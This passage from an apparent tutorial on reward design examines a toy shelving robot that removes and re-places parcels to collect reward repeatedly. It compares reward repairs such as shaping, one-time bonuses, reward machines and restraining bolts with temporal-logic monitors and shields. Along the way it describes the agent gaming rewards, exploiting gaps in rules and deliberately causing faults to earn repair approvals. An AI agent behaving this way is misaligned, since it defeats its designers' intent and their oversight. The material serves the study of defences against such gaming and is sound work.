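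| Wait with both on the shelf | 0.95 × 2 − 2 | −0.10 |
| Finish with both on the shelf | 5 + 0.95 × 0 − 2 | +3.00 |

Removing a parcel and putting it back now has a negative return, −1.05 + 0.95 × 0.90 = −0.195. The intended run earns 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.95² × 3, or about 4.51, the same as the discounted value of the +5 alone on the third step. The robot still receives positive rewards early in the intended run. The formula includes γ, so the rewards adjust when the designer changes the discount factor.

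The shaping rewards need to replace the +1 rewards, because shaping preserves the best policy of whatever reward it is added to, including a bad reward. If the designer kept the original table and added shaping on top, the values of both options with a full shelf would fall by 2, to 7.74 for cycling and 3 for finishing, so the robot would still cycle.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that a bonus for moving between states that lacks this form may change the best policy unless the designer assumes more about the environment. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular case, as the +1 is at a discount factor of 0.9, but the designer has to calculate that case to find out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem by characterising every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies.

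The guarantee covers which policy is best but implies little about how the agent learns it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent makes the same updates whether it receives shaping rewards or instead starts with its value estimates raised by the potential. Shaping therefore works like a hint at the start of training. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, emphasise that how much the hint helps depends on the other initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. Shaping doesn't prevent a robot that is still exploring from taking parcels down.

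### Paying once for each parcel

Many designers would first think to keep the +1 but give it only once per parcel. This works at every discount factor. The robot can earn at most 2 from placements, and once it has both bonuses, another lap adds no reward and delays the +5 by two steps.

The reward now requires memory to distinguish a parcel's first placement from a repeat. The designer can provide this by adding a flag to the state for each parcel, set when that parcel earns its bonus. Each parcel can then be never shelved, on the shelf, or back on the floor after being shelved, so the two parcels have nine combinations instead of four.

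The robot should be able to see the flags too. Otherwise, placing A on an empty shelf sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0 for no reason the robot can see, and its estimate of that action's value falls in between. The extra states are manageable for two parcels, but for twenty the number of states rises from about a million (2²⁰) to about 3.5 billion (3²⁰).

### Automata that track the history

A reward machine is a more general way to make a reward depend on past events. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states with rules for moving between them. After each action, the machine reads the current labels, moves to its next state and outputs a reward. In the paper's main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the robot has the coffee, then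 moves to a second state, in which delivery earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward.

A machine for parcel A could look like this, with an identical one for B:

| Machine state | What happens | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shelved | A goes on the shelf | Shelved | +1 |
| Shelved | A stays on the shelf | Shelved | 0 |
| Shelved | A comes off the shelf | Broken | 0 |
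| Broken | Anything | Broken | 0 |

The designer can also give the +5 only if neither machine is in its "broken" state. Removing a parcel then forfeits the whole final reward, whatever the discount factor. But after a single removal the robot has little left to lose, because nothing it does later can restore the +5.

Toro Icarte and colleagues showed that an agent with such a reward faces an ordinary Markov decision process if its state includes both the environment's state and the machine's, so existing learning algorithms work unmodified. The machine's memory is finite, so it can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times a parcel has gone up.

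An automaton doesn't by itself stop an agent from repeating a loop to collect reward. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (Lenaers and van Otterlo, 2021) points out that the designer still has to decide whether the agent can earn a rule's reward once or many times, and how to discount it so that the agent can't exploit it forever. If the automaton above returned to "never shelved" whenever A came down, it would still reward the original loop.

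Designers can also use an existing runtime monitor to repair a reward. *RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) connects a monitor to a standard library of training environments and turns its verdicts into rewards. In the sample configuration, the reward is 1 for a definite "true", -1 for a definite "false", and 0 for a provisional verdict. The same monitor could have been part of an enforcer, but here it only changes the agent's reward after the agent has acted.

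### The restraining bolt

Sometimes the person who writes the rule has no access to the agent's internals. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, designed a method for this situation and named it after a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. The agent perceives one set of features and the bolt perceives another. The rules are formulas in a temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, and each rule has a reward attached. The construction has four steps:

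1. Software translates each rule into an automaton that reads the bolt's labels one step at a time. The automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the run so far satisfies the rule.
2. After each action, the bolt reads the labels and advances every automaton.
3. The bolt passes the automata's current states to the agent, which treats them as extra features of its own state.
4. The agent receives its ordinary reward, plus the reward attached to each rule whose automaton is in an accepting state.

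If the agent's states form a set S and the automata's states form sets Q₁ to Qₘ, the agent learns on the product Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that a policy optimal on this product is optimal for the combined rewards, even though the agent never sees the labels. In one step of the proof, they drop the current labels from the calculation of what happens next, which is valid only if the agent's own features and the automata's states predict the next labels as well as the current labels would.

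Their serving robot carries drinks and snacks to guests at a party and earns a reward for each delivery. It can't recognise people or remember who has received what, so without the bolt it learns only to take one item to someone by the shortest path. The bolt can identify the guests, estimate their ages and keep track of deliveries. Its rule is that every guest must receive exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The "exactly one" condition is very close to the parcel requirement, because a second drink for the same guest must not count as more work done.

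De Giacomo and colleagues simulated this with two guests and four deliveries to make. After about a minute of simulation, the robot had learned a policy that satisfied the rule. In the video game Breakout, where the player clears bricks with a ball, they required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. An agent that could move and shoot trained for five minutes on a wall of 4 by 6 bricks, and one that could only move trained for an hour on 4 by 5 bricks. They also had a small robot visit coloured cells in a set order. They chose the time limit for each training run so that the agent would always find a policy consistent with the rules. The experiments therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it would fail within a fixed training time.

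The bolt's rewards still need to be the right size. De Giacomo and colleagues say that the bolt has to know the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards, and they leave the choice of scale outside their paper. Suppose a bolt gives the parcel robot an extra reward r for finishing with both parcels on the shelf if neither ever came down, and the original +1 rewards remain. At a discount factor of 0.95, cycling is worth 9.74 and finishing is worth 5 + r, so r must exceed 4.74. At 0.99 it must exceed 44.75. (In their experiments, training also restarted whenever the rules had become impossible to satisfy. That would cut the parcel loop short at the first removal.)

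The timing of the reward also matters. The robot satisfies the rule that shelved parcels stay shelved before it does anything, so if the bolt rewarded this at every step, the robot could earn reward indefinitely by waiting. De Giacomo and colleagues address this with a special label that marks the end of a run, which lets the bolt give the reward only then.

In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) tested bolts whose labels came from imperfect image classifiers. The bolt deducted some reward when a classifier's confidence was low. In one task the agent could visit either of two corners of a grid, and it chose the corner that the classifier recognised more reliably. Another rule was to visit a corner "only once", and the researchers judged by inspection that two learning algorithms followed it. But their formula requires only that some visit be the last, so an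 agent that visited five times would also satisfy it. The agent also lost 1.5 points with every step, which was enough to discourage it from going back. On Breakout, their agent did not learn the task at all.

### How the repairs compare with enforcement

Enforcement has its clearest advantage early in learning. An agent discovers that an action loses reward by trying it, and many learning methods keep trying random actions for a long time. De Giacomo and colleagues had their agents act at random on 20% of steps. A parcel robot doing the same beside a full shelf would choose at random among removing A, removing B, waiting and finishing, so it would take a parcel down on about 10% of its steps there, even if it had already learned that finishing is best. No reward can prevent these removals, but an enforcer can block them from the first step if its labels and model are correct. De Giacomo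 and colleagues state that their bolt does not guarantee that the agent keeps the rules during or after training.

Enforcement also depends less on tuning. Whether it blocks a removal doesn't depend on the discount factor or the size of the bonus. With removal blocked, the robot can place each parcel only once, so even the original reward table is safe at every discount factor. This advantage is mainly over charges and bolts, because potential-based shaping and one-time bonuses also prevent the loop at every discount factor, without a second program.

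A repaired reward has the advantage when nobody has a model of the environment, because enforcing a rule requires knowing in advance which actions would break it. This is trivial for a command called "remove", but if an arm might knock a parcel off while reaching past it, someone has to model the arm. An agent trained with a penalty can instead learn from experience which movements incur it. But a designer who wants a guarantee needs a model either way. De Giacomo and colleagues note that proving a learned policy obeys a restraining bolt requires a model of how actions affect the bolt's labels, and Abel and colleagues' algorithm for constructing rewards needs a full description of the environment. Skalse and Abate point out that some reward can capture an instruction about what is possible, such as "always be able to return to the start", in any one environment, but writing that reward amounts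 to listing the states from which return is possible.

The last difference concerns undoing work for convenience. Suppose A is on the shelf and partly blocks the space for B. Working around A takes the robot six steps. Taking A down, placing B and putting A back takes three. The robot then finishes in one more step. At a discount factor of 0.95, the two plans have these returns:

| Reward | Work around A | Take A down and put it back |
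|---|---|---|
| Original table | 4.45 | 6.14 |
| Charge of 1 for each removal | 4.45 | 5.14 |
| Potential-based shaping | 2.68 | 3.29 |
| One-time bonus for each parcel | 4.45 | 5.24 |
| Automaton that cancels the +5 after a removal | 4.45 | 0.95 |

Under the first four rewards, the robot takes A down. A penalty would have to exceed 1.69 to stop this, well above the 0.46 that ends the loop. Shaping can't stop it, because shaping doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward, and the robot earns more by finishing sooner. Under shaping, removing a parcel and replacing it lowers the return by exactly as much as waiting for two steps.

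Whether this is a failure depends on why the designer cares about removals. If the designer worried only that the robot would never finish, the shortcut is a good solution, and an enforcer that blocks it slows the robot for no benefit. If a shelved parcel is fragile, or another system has already recorded it as delivered, even a brief removal does harm.

A repaired reward is enough when the loop was the only problem, mistakes during training do little harm, as in simulation, and the designer can use a repair that doesn't need retuning. Of the four repairs, shaping and one-time bonuses seem the best first choices. A small penalty is the worst, since it can appear to work in testing and then fail after an unrelated change. An enforced rule is necessary when a single violation would do serious harm, when the agent learns on real equipment, or when it might undo work for reasons nobody has thought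 of.

Using both is often sensible. The repaired reward leaves the robot nothing to gain by looking for gaps in the rule, while the enforcer keeps its random early actions and shortcuts from doing harm. Shaping combines particularly well with an enforcer because Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem holds in any Markov decision process, and a task with certain actions blocked in certain states is still one. Shaping therefore still preserves the best of the policies that the enforcer allows. Adding a penalty to the reward each time the enforcer blocks an action is a further change that the theorem doesn't cover.

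## Writing a rule that forbids the exploit and still permits the task

A person understands "do not undo completed work" immediately, but a program needs definitions of "completed work" and "undoing." The designer also has to decide what the robot may do when work should be undone, such as when a parcel is in the wrong place. Small changes in wording matter, because one sensible-sounding version of the rule permits the whole exploit and another requires something that no enforcer can guarantee.

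### From a sentence to a formula

Most work on enforcing rules for reinforcement learning agents uses linear temporal logic (LTL), according to the survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022). LTL adds a few operators about time to the logical operators "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Each formula is true or false of a run, which LTL treats as an endless sequence of steps. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) extends a finite run by repeating its last state forever.

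For the parcels, each step can list the labels that are true just before the robot acts and the action it has chosen. In the intended run, the shelf is empty at step 1 and the robot chooses placeA. At step 2, shelvedA is true and the robot chooses placeB. At step 3, shelvedA and shelvedB are both true and the robot chooses finish. After that, the labels don't change and the robot does nothing.

Five operators are enough for the rules below:

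| Formula | Reading | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at the following step |
| G p | always p | p is true at this step and at every later step |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at this step or at some later step |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| p W q | p weak until q | p U q is true, or p stays true forever and q never comes |

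A formula is true of a run if it is true at the first step. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) takes only X ("next") and U ("until") as basic and defines the other temporal operators from them. For example, "eventually p" is "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never happens.

The requirement that parcel A stays on the shelf becomes

G(shelvedA → X shelvedA).

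The formula requires that if A is on the shelf at any step, it is also there at the next step. The formula relates only consecutive steps but covers the whole future, because if A is on the shelf at step 5, it must be there at step 6, then at step 7, and so on. It is equivalent to G(shelvedA → G shelvedA), and a monitor can check it by storing only the previous step's label. The designer writes the same formula for B and joins the two with "and".

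### Four common patterns

Longer formulas are easy to get wrong. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of a rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. Writing this rule in LTL takes five nested "untils". The paper proposes that engineers start from a catalogue of common patterns instead of writing each formula from scratch.

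To test whether people's rules follow a few patterns, the three researchers collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering areas such as hardware, avionics and databases. They found that 511 (92%) matched one of their eight patterns. The sample was skewed, since 304 of the specifications came from the researchers themselves, their collaborators and their students, but the most common patterns were the same in the rest. About ten specifications were clearly wrong, because the formula either didn't match its description in words or made no sense.

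Four of the patterns account for 86% of the collection, and they are also the four that Mallozzi and colleagues chose for their monitoring framework:

| Pattern | Parcel example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence: something never happens | The robot never removes A | G ¬removeA |
| Universality: something is always true | Once A is on the shelf, it is always on the shelf | G(shelvedA → G shelvedA) |
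| Precedence: one thing happens only after another | The robot does not finish before both parcels have been on the shelf | ¬finish W (shelvedA ∧ shelvedB) |
| Response: one thing always leads to another | If the robot removes A, it eventually places A again | G(removeA → F placeA) |

The universality example applies only after A reaches the shelf. Dwyer and colleagues call the part of the run where a rule applies its scope. A scope can be the whole run, the part before or after some event, or the part between two events. A fifth kind begins with one event and lasts until another, even if the second never comes.

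Even short formulas like these are easy to get wrong. A robot that shelves both parcels, takes A down and then finishes still satisfies the precedence rule, because both parcels were on the shelf earlier. If the designer wants them there at the end, the formula should be G(finish → shelvedA ∧ shelvedB). Replacing "F placeA" with "F shelvedA" would make the response rule useless, because A is still on the shelf at the step when the robot chooses to remove it, so "eventually shelved" is already true.

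### Rules about the shelf and rules about the robot

"Once shelved, always shelved" is a state rule because it concerns where the parcel is, while "never remove a shelved parcel" is an action rule because it concerns what the robot does. The two rules forbid the same runs in the small model of the parcel task, where a parcel comes down only when the robot removes it. On a real shelf, a parcel can also slide off or a person can take it, which breaks the state rule but not the action rule.

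*Events in Property Patterns*, which extends the catalogue of Dwyer and colleagues, treats a change in a variable's value as an event. By this definition, A comes down whenever shelvedA is true at one step and false at the next. The state rule forbids that event whatever its cause, so the robot can break the rule without doing anything wrong.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into those an enforcer can prevent, called controllable, and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. If an event it can only observe breaks the rule, the enforcer can detect the breach but can't stop it. So a rule is enforceable only if no such event can break it in a run that has complied so far.

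Their example of an enforceable rule forbids logging in for at least three time units after a failure. The enforcer cannot prevent failures or speed up the clock, but it can refuse every login until enough time has passed. It can observe a falling parcel but cannot stop it, so the state rule is unenforceable wherever parcels can fall. The action rule is enforceable because only a "remove" command can break it, and the enforcer can block that command.

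Mallozzi and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with an agent that crosses a grid containing water, doors and light switches. One rule requires the light to be always on wherever the agent detects a light switch. In their example the light is initially off, so under a literal reading the agent breaks the rule as soon as it sees the switch. A separate rule requires the agent to press the switch if the light is off, which it can do.

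The action rule also has a weakness, because it covers only the commands on the designer's list. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the designer has identified every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. For the parcels, a rule about the "remove" command does not cover an arm knocking A off while reaching for B.

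The robot could also use this gap to restore the original loop. If a carelessly placed parcel falls off one step later, the robot can place A carelessly, wait for it to fall, and place it again. Each lap takes two steps and earns 1, as in the original exploit, and the action rule permits it.

It makes sense, then, to enforce the action rule and monitor the state rule. If a parcel comes down without a "remove" command, the monitor reports it and a person can check whether the robot was responsible.

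### Permitting honest rework

Both rules also forbid removals the designer would want. If the robot puts A across the middle of the shelf and leaves no room for B, it can neither move A nor place B, so it can only wait forever or finish without reward.

One tempting relaxation is to let the robot remove a parcel if it puts the parcel back within k steps. For k = 3 the rule is

G(removeA → X placeA ∨ XX placeA ∨ XXX placeA).

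This rule prevents the robot from leaving A on the floor, but it doesn't stop the loop. The exploit puts the parcel back on the next step, so it satisfies the rule even when k is 1. With k = 1, an enforcer would force the robot to take the step that earns the reward, and the robot could then remove the parcel again.

A limit on the number of removals works better. Dwyer and colleagues call this pattern bounded existence, and it was rare in their collection, with a single example. "At most one removal of A" is

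G(removeA → X G ¬removeA),

which means that after one removal there is never another. Higher limits need more nesting, so it is easier to describe the rule as a counter that blocks removals once it reaches the limit.

Such a budget limits the damage, but the robot has a reason to spend all of it. With one removal allowed per parcel and a discount factor of 0.95, the best plan is to place both parcels, remove and replace A, remove and replace B, and then finish. The return is

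1 + 0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 7.26,

compared with 6.46 for honest work. A larger budget makes the run longer and increases the gain:

| Removals allowed per parcel | Steps in the best run | Return at γ = 0.95 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.46 | 6.89 |
| 1 | 7 | 7.26 | 8.62 |
| 2 | 11 | 7.90 | 10.28 |
| 5 | 23 | 9.21 | 14.88 |
| No limit | Never finishes | 10.74 | 50.75 |

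At a discount factor of 0.9 the robot doesn't use the budget, because each lap then loses slightly more reward than it gains. In the other cases it eventually finishes, which is an improvement on the original loop, but it first uses up the budget needlessly. If it then misplaces B on the final placement, it can't correct the mistake.

This problem disappears if the designer also uses one-time bonuses, because the robot would have no reason to remove a parcel unless something is wrong with it. The budget then serves as an allowance for mistakes, as the designer intended.

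Another rule could permit a removal only when there is a recorded fault. A scanner could set a label misplacedB whenever B is in the wrong position, and the rule would be G(removeB → misplacedB). But the robot can cause the fault by misplacing B. With the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, it earns 6.88 by placing A, misplacing B, moving B to the right position and finishing, compared with 6.46 for placing B correctly the first time. If it misplaces B every time, it can repeat the cycle forever and earn the same 10.74 as in the original exploit.

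A person's approval is harder to produce at will, but the formula needs care here too. The obvious choice is the precedence pattern, ¬removeA W approvedA, where approvedA is true at the step when a person approves the removal. Dwyer and colleagues warn that precedence does not match events one to one. A single approval would therefore permit any number of removals afterwards. To require a new approval each time, the designer adds a second condition:

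(¬removeA W approvedA) ∧ G(removeA → X(¬removeA W approvedA)).

After each removal, the added part forbids the robot from removing A again until another approval arrives. A monitor needs only one bit of memory to track this, which an approval switches on and a removal switches off.

Fault records and approvals help only if the robot can't write them itself. Schneider likewise requires that an enforcer's internal state be out of reach of the program it controls. Even then, a robot that earns a reward for every placement gains by misplacing parcels on purpose so that an honest supervisor approves the repair. With one-time bonuses, misplacing B and correcting the mistake is worth 6.02, less than the 6.46 for getting it right, so the robot needs approval only when it has made a real mistake.

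### What an enforcer can guarantee

A safety property is a rule whose violations each occur at a specific step and can't be undone by later steps. The part of the run up to and including that step is called a bad prefix. For example, "never remove a shelved parcel" is a safety property, and "place A, remove A" is a bad prefix because the robot has broken the rule whatever it does next.

A liveness property is a rule that something must eventually happen, such as "eventually finish". No finite run can break a rule of this kind. For example, a robot that has waited for a million steps can still place both parcels and finish.

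Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. The safety part excludes runs that reach a point after which the rule can't be kept. The liveness part excludes runs that never reach such a point but still break the rule. For the rule "shelve both parcels, take neither down, and finish", the safety part forbids taking a parcel down or finishing before both are shelved. The liveness part requires the robot to finish eventually, which rules out waiting forever.

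Schneider showed why this distinction matters for enforcement. He considered enforcers that watch a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a rule, and he identified three limits on what they can do:

- They see only the current run, so they can't enforce rules that compare it with other possible runs. Some rules about leaking secrets are of this kind.
- They don't know the future. If a partial run breaks the rule, they have to reject it even if later steps could have put things right, because the program might stop there.
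- They have to reject a forbidden run after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that fits within all three limits is a safety property, so these enforcers can't guarantee any other kind of property. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. An enforcer can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, an enforcer can block every action except "finish" once both parcels are on the shelf, but if it can only block actions or stop the robot, it can't make the robot finish.

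Not every safety property is enforceable, though. Schneider compares two safety properties, one limiting how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource and the other limiting the wait in program steps. An enforcer can guarantee the limit on steps by stopping the program, but it cannot guarantee the limit on seconds, because time passes even when the program is stopped. For the parcels, stopping the robot would guarantee that it never goes beyond ten steps without finishing, but the parcels would stay on the floor.

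Mallozzi and colleagues give the rule that a car signalling left must eventually turn, which is a liveness property. Their version with a 10-second deadline is a safety property, but an enforcer still can't guarantee the turn by blocking the car's other actions. It would have to turn the wheel itself, and the road would have to be clear. In their grid experiments, Mallozzi and colleagues handled response rules by requiring the response at the next step. They could do this because they knew the agent would always be able to press the switch or open the door at that moment.

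The candidate rules for the parcels compare as follows:

| Rule | Type | Can an enforcer guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never removes a parcel | Safety | Yes, by blocking the command |
| A shelved parcel stays shelved | Safety | Only if it can prevent everything that might bring a parcel down |
| The robot removes each parcel at most once | Safety | Yes, by counting removals |
| Each removal needs a new approval | Safety | Yes, if the approval record is reliable |
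| The robot puts a removed parcel back within three steps | Safety | Only if it can choose the robot's action and placing the parcel is always possible in time |
| The robot eventually puts a removed parcel back | Liveness | No |
| The robot eventually finishes | Liveness | No |

Basin and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether an enforcer exists for a rule that a finite automaton can express and, if so, construct it. This can require a great deal of computation in the worst case. They also proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether an enforcer exists for rules that need a context-free grammar.

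Schneider also showed that if each of several enforcers stops the program when its own rule is about to be broken, together they enforce all the rules. The designer can therefore write one small rule per parcel. An enforcer for a stricter rule also enforces any weaker one, but it may forbid good runs. For example, the rule "Never touch a parcel" prevents the robot from undoing its work, but also prevents it from doing the work at all.

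*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a more powerful enforcer, the edit automaton, can enforce more than safety properties. It can hold actions back, release them later and insert new ones. The program runs as if its actions had taken effect, but the automaton carries them out only once the whole sequence obeys the rule, much as a database handles a transaction. The paper also requires transparency, which means that the enforcer never alters behaviour that already obeys the rule.

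They proved that edit automata can enforce what they call renewal properties, provided that software can check each finite run and that doing nothing counts as keeping the rule. Under a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many moments. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties. One of their examples is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit.

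"A robot that does anything must eventually finish" has the same form. An edit automaton would hold back every action until the robot chose to finish, then perform them all. If the robot never chose to finish, nothing would happen, and the rule would still hold because it allows an empty run. The enforcer prevents unfinished work but doesn't ensure that the parcels are shelved.

Even an edit automaton cannot enforce the rule "Whatever the robot removes, it eventually puts back" when there are two parcels. The robot can remove A, remove B, replace A, remove A again, replace B, remove B again, and so on. It always puts each parcel back eventually, but after the first removal the two are never on the shelf at the same time. An enforcer that waits until both are on the shelf would hold back the whole run, although the run obeys the rule.

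Holding actions back is also impossible for most robots. If an enforcer held back a robot's removal of A, the robot would see through its camera that A was still on the shelf. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email, which an enforcer cannot hold back while the program waits for a reply. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a corresponding limit for language-model agents whose tool calls are irreversible.

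Könighofer and colleagues raise a further problem with the classical theory. Its enforcers step in only when the next action would break the rule, which may be too late for a learning agent in a physical environment. A car about to hit a wall, for example, may have no safe action left. The rule against removing parcels avoids this problem because the robot can always wait instead. But if a rule requires both parcels to be shelved by step ten, the enforcer has to act while there is still time to shelve them. Shields can handle such cases because they use a model of the environment to look ahead, and they can sometimes ensure progress as well.

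### Kept, broken or undecided

A monitor has to give a verdict on a run that is still going on. With only "true" and "false" available, it would often have to commit itself too early. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts:

- **Kept:** every possible continuation satisfies the rule.
- **Broken:** no possible continuation satisfies it.
- **Undecided:** some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

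Their example comes from C++ programs, which can fail if they start parallel threads before initialisation is complete. The rule is "no new thread until initialisation". Starting a thread too early breaks it. If initialisation finishes first, the rule is satisfied and the monitor can stop. Until one of these happens, the verdict is undecided.

The rule against undoing work takes the same form if the designer writes it as "no removal until the robot finishes", or ¬removeA W finish. The verdict is undecided after "place A". It changes to broken if the robot then removes A, and to kept if the robot finishes without removing A.

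Replacing W with U would also require the robot to finish eventually, but the monitor's verdicts would be the same on every finite run. The two formulas differ only for a robot that goes on forever without removing A or finishing, and under both, the monitor outputs "undecided" at every step of such a run. Writing U therefore doesn't enable the monitor to detect a robot that never finishes, though a designer might expect it to.

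A monitor for "eventually finish" alone reports "kept" as soon as the robot finishes, but it can never report "broken". A monitor for the response rule, "every removal leads to a replacement", is even less informative. Its verdict stays undecided while the robot repeatedly removes and replaces A, because the robot might still either continue properly or leave the parcel on the floor.

Mallozzi and colleagues mention a version of the monitor with four verdicts, which splits "undecided" into "presumably kept" and "presumably broken". During the exploit, that monitor would report "presumably broken" after each removal and "presumably kept" after each replacement. Someone reading the log could notice the alternation and suspect a loop, even though the robot would never have broken the rule.

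## Building the monitor and the shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, gave the standard construction of a shield for a learning agent:

1. Choose the labels that the rule needs.
2. Compile the rule into a finite automaton that reads the labels and actions one step at a time.
3. Pair the automaton's states with the states of an environment model.
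4. Delete every pair from which a violation can't be ruled out, and repeat until there is nothing more to delete.
5. During the run, allow only actions that are certain to stay within the remaining pairs.

The first two steps produce a monitor, and the other three turn it into a shield.

### The monitor

The rule that shelved parcels stay shelved needs two labels, shelvedA and shelvedB. Existing software can translate the formula for parcel A into an automaton with the same three states as the reward machine described earlier: "never shelved", "shelved" and "broken".

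Adding the same automaton for B gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of states. In five of these, at least one automaton is in its broken state. The software can merge those five into one, which leaves five states. At each step the monitor looks up its next state in a table, so checks don't get slower as a run goes on.

### A slot at the edge of the shelf

In the original task, the shield hardly needs to look ahead, because only a removal breaks the rule and the robot can always wait instead. Suppose instead that the shelf has two slots, with the second at the edge, and that the first parcel always goes in the inner slot. A parcel at the edge may fall during any later step, including the step in which the robot finishes, unless the robot fitted a bracket before placing it. Fitting the bracket takes one step and earns no reward.

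If an enforcer's model includes the places parcels can fall from, it can keep the robot from putting a parcel there, though it can't stop one that is falling.

A one-step checker, which blocks an action only if that action could break the rule immediately, is not enough. With one parcel on the shelf and no bracket, it permits the second placement, because both parcels are on the shelf when the step ends. After that, every available action could break the rule. A parcel may fall while the robot waits, finishes or fits the bracket, and removing a parcel breaks the rule directly.

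The shield avoids this by working backwards from the violation. Let D₀ contain only the broken state. Then compute

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : every action in s has a possible outcome in Dᵢ}

until the set stops growing. The states left outside it form the winning region W, where the robot can always keep the rule, whatever the environment does. In each of these states, the shield allows

{a : every possible outcome of a lies in W}.

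The two parcels are interchangeable for this purpose, so the model needs six states for the number of parcels on the shelf and whether the bracket is in place, plus one for a finished run. In the first round, the computation deletes the state with two parcels and no bracket, since every action there might lead to a violation. In the second round it deletes nothing, because a robot with one parcel on the shelf and no bracket can still wait safely. The result is:

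| On the shelf | Bracket fitted? | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Place, fit bracket, wait, finish | – |
| One parcel | No | Fit bracket, wait, finish | Place, remove |
| Two parcels | No | Deleted: no action is safe | All |
| Nothing | Yes | Place, wait, finish | – |
| One parcel | Yes | Place, wait, finish | Remove |
| Two parcels | Yes | Wait, finish | Remove |

In the best run, the agent now places a parcel, fits the bracket, places the other parcel and finishes. At a discount factor of 0.95, this earns 1 + 0.95² + 5 × 0.95³ ≈ 6.19, compared with 6.46 for the original honest run. The return is lower because fitting the bracket delays the later rewards by one step.

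If there is no bracket, the shield never allows the second placement. The robot can shelve one parcel for a reward of 1, but it can't complete the task. The construction gives no warning of this, because a robot that waits forever never breaks the rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The tank holds 100 litres, and an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring the level to the forbidden 100. Pairing the rule with the tank model produced 602 states.

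The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but the graph can become enormous. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. Designers can keep the model small by leaving out whatever doesn't affect the rule. If the rule is that a delivery drone must not crash, for example, the model can leave out the temperature or the destination.

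### The guarantee and its assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that every run under the shield keeps the rule and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. They also proved that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

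The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The model includes everything the real environment can do. It may also include things that never happen, but these can make the shield block harmless actions.
- The labels are correct.
- The run starts in the winning region.
- Every command passes through the shield before it takes effect.

The designer doesn't need to know any probabilities, because the construction treats the environment as an opponent that may choose the worst possible outcome. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which a simulated drone delivers packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone. In the model, the second drone tries to collide with the first. The shielded agent never collided in training, and the guarantee holds however the second drone flies.

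If the environment does something the model rules out, the shield allows every action from then on. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the shield. If a bracketed parcel fell, for example, the shield would stop restraining the robot. Designers therefore need a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available, for unexpected situations.

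### Offering safe actions or overriding unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works with almost any agent, including one that has already been trained without a shield.

With a post-posed shield, the return can depend heavily on which action replaces the unsafe one. Suppose the robot learned its policy on the original shelf and tries to place the second parcel without fitting the bracket. If the shield always substitutes "wait", nothing changes, so the robot repeats the same choice forever. If it substitutes "finish", the run ends with one parcel on the shelf. Both give a return of 1. If it substitutes "fit bracket", the robot's next attempt succeeds and it earns the full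 6.19. All three substitutes are safe, and the basic construction picks one arbitrarily.

Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can use the first safe one. This helps if the agent's second choice is sensible, but a robot that never learned what the bracket is for might well rank "finish" second. The designer can avoid this by choosing replacement actions that bring the task closer to completion. Any type of shield also affects what the agent learns.

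### When some risk is acceptable

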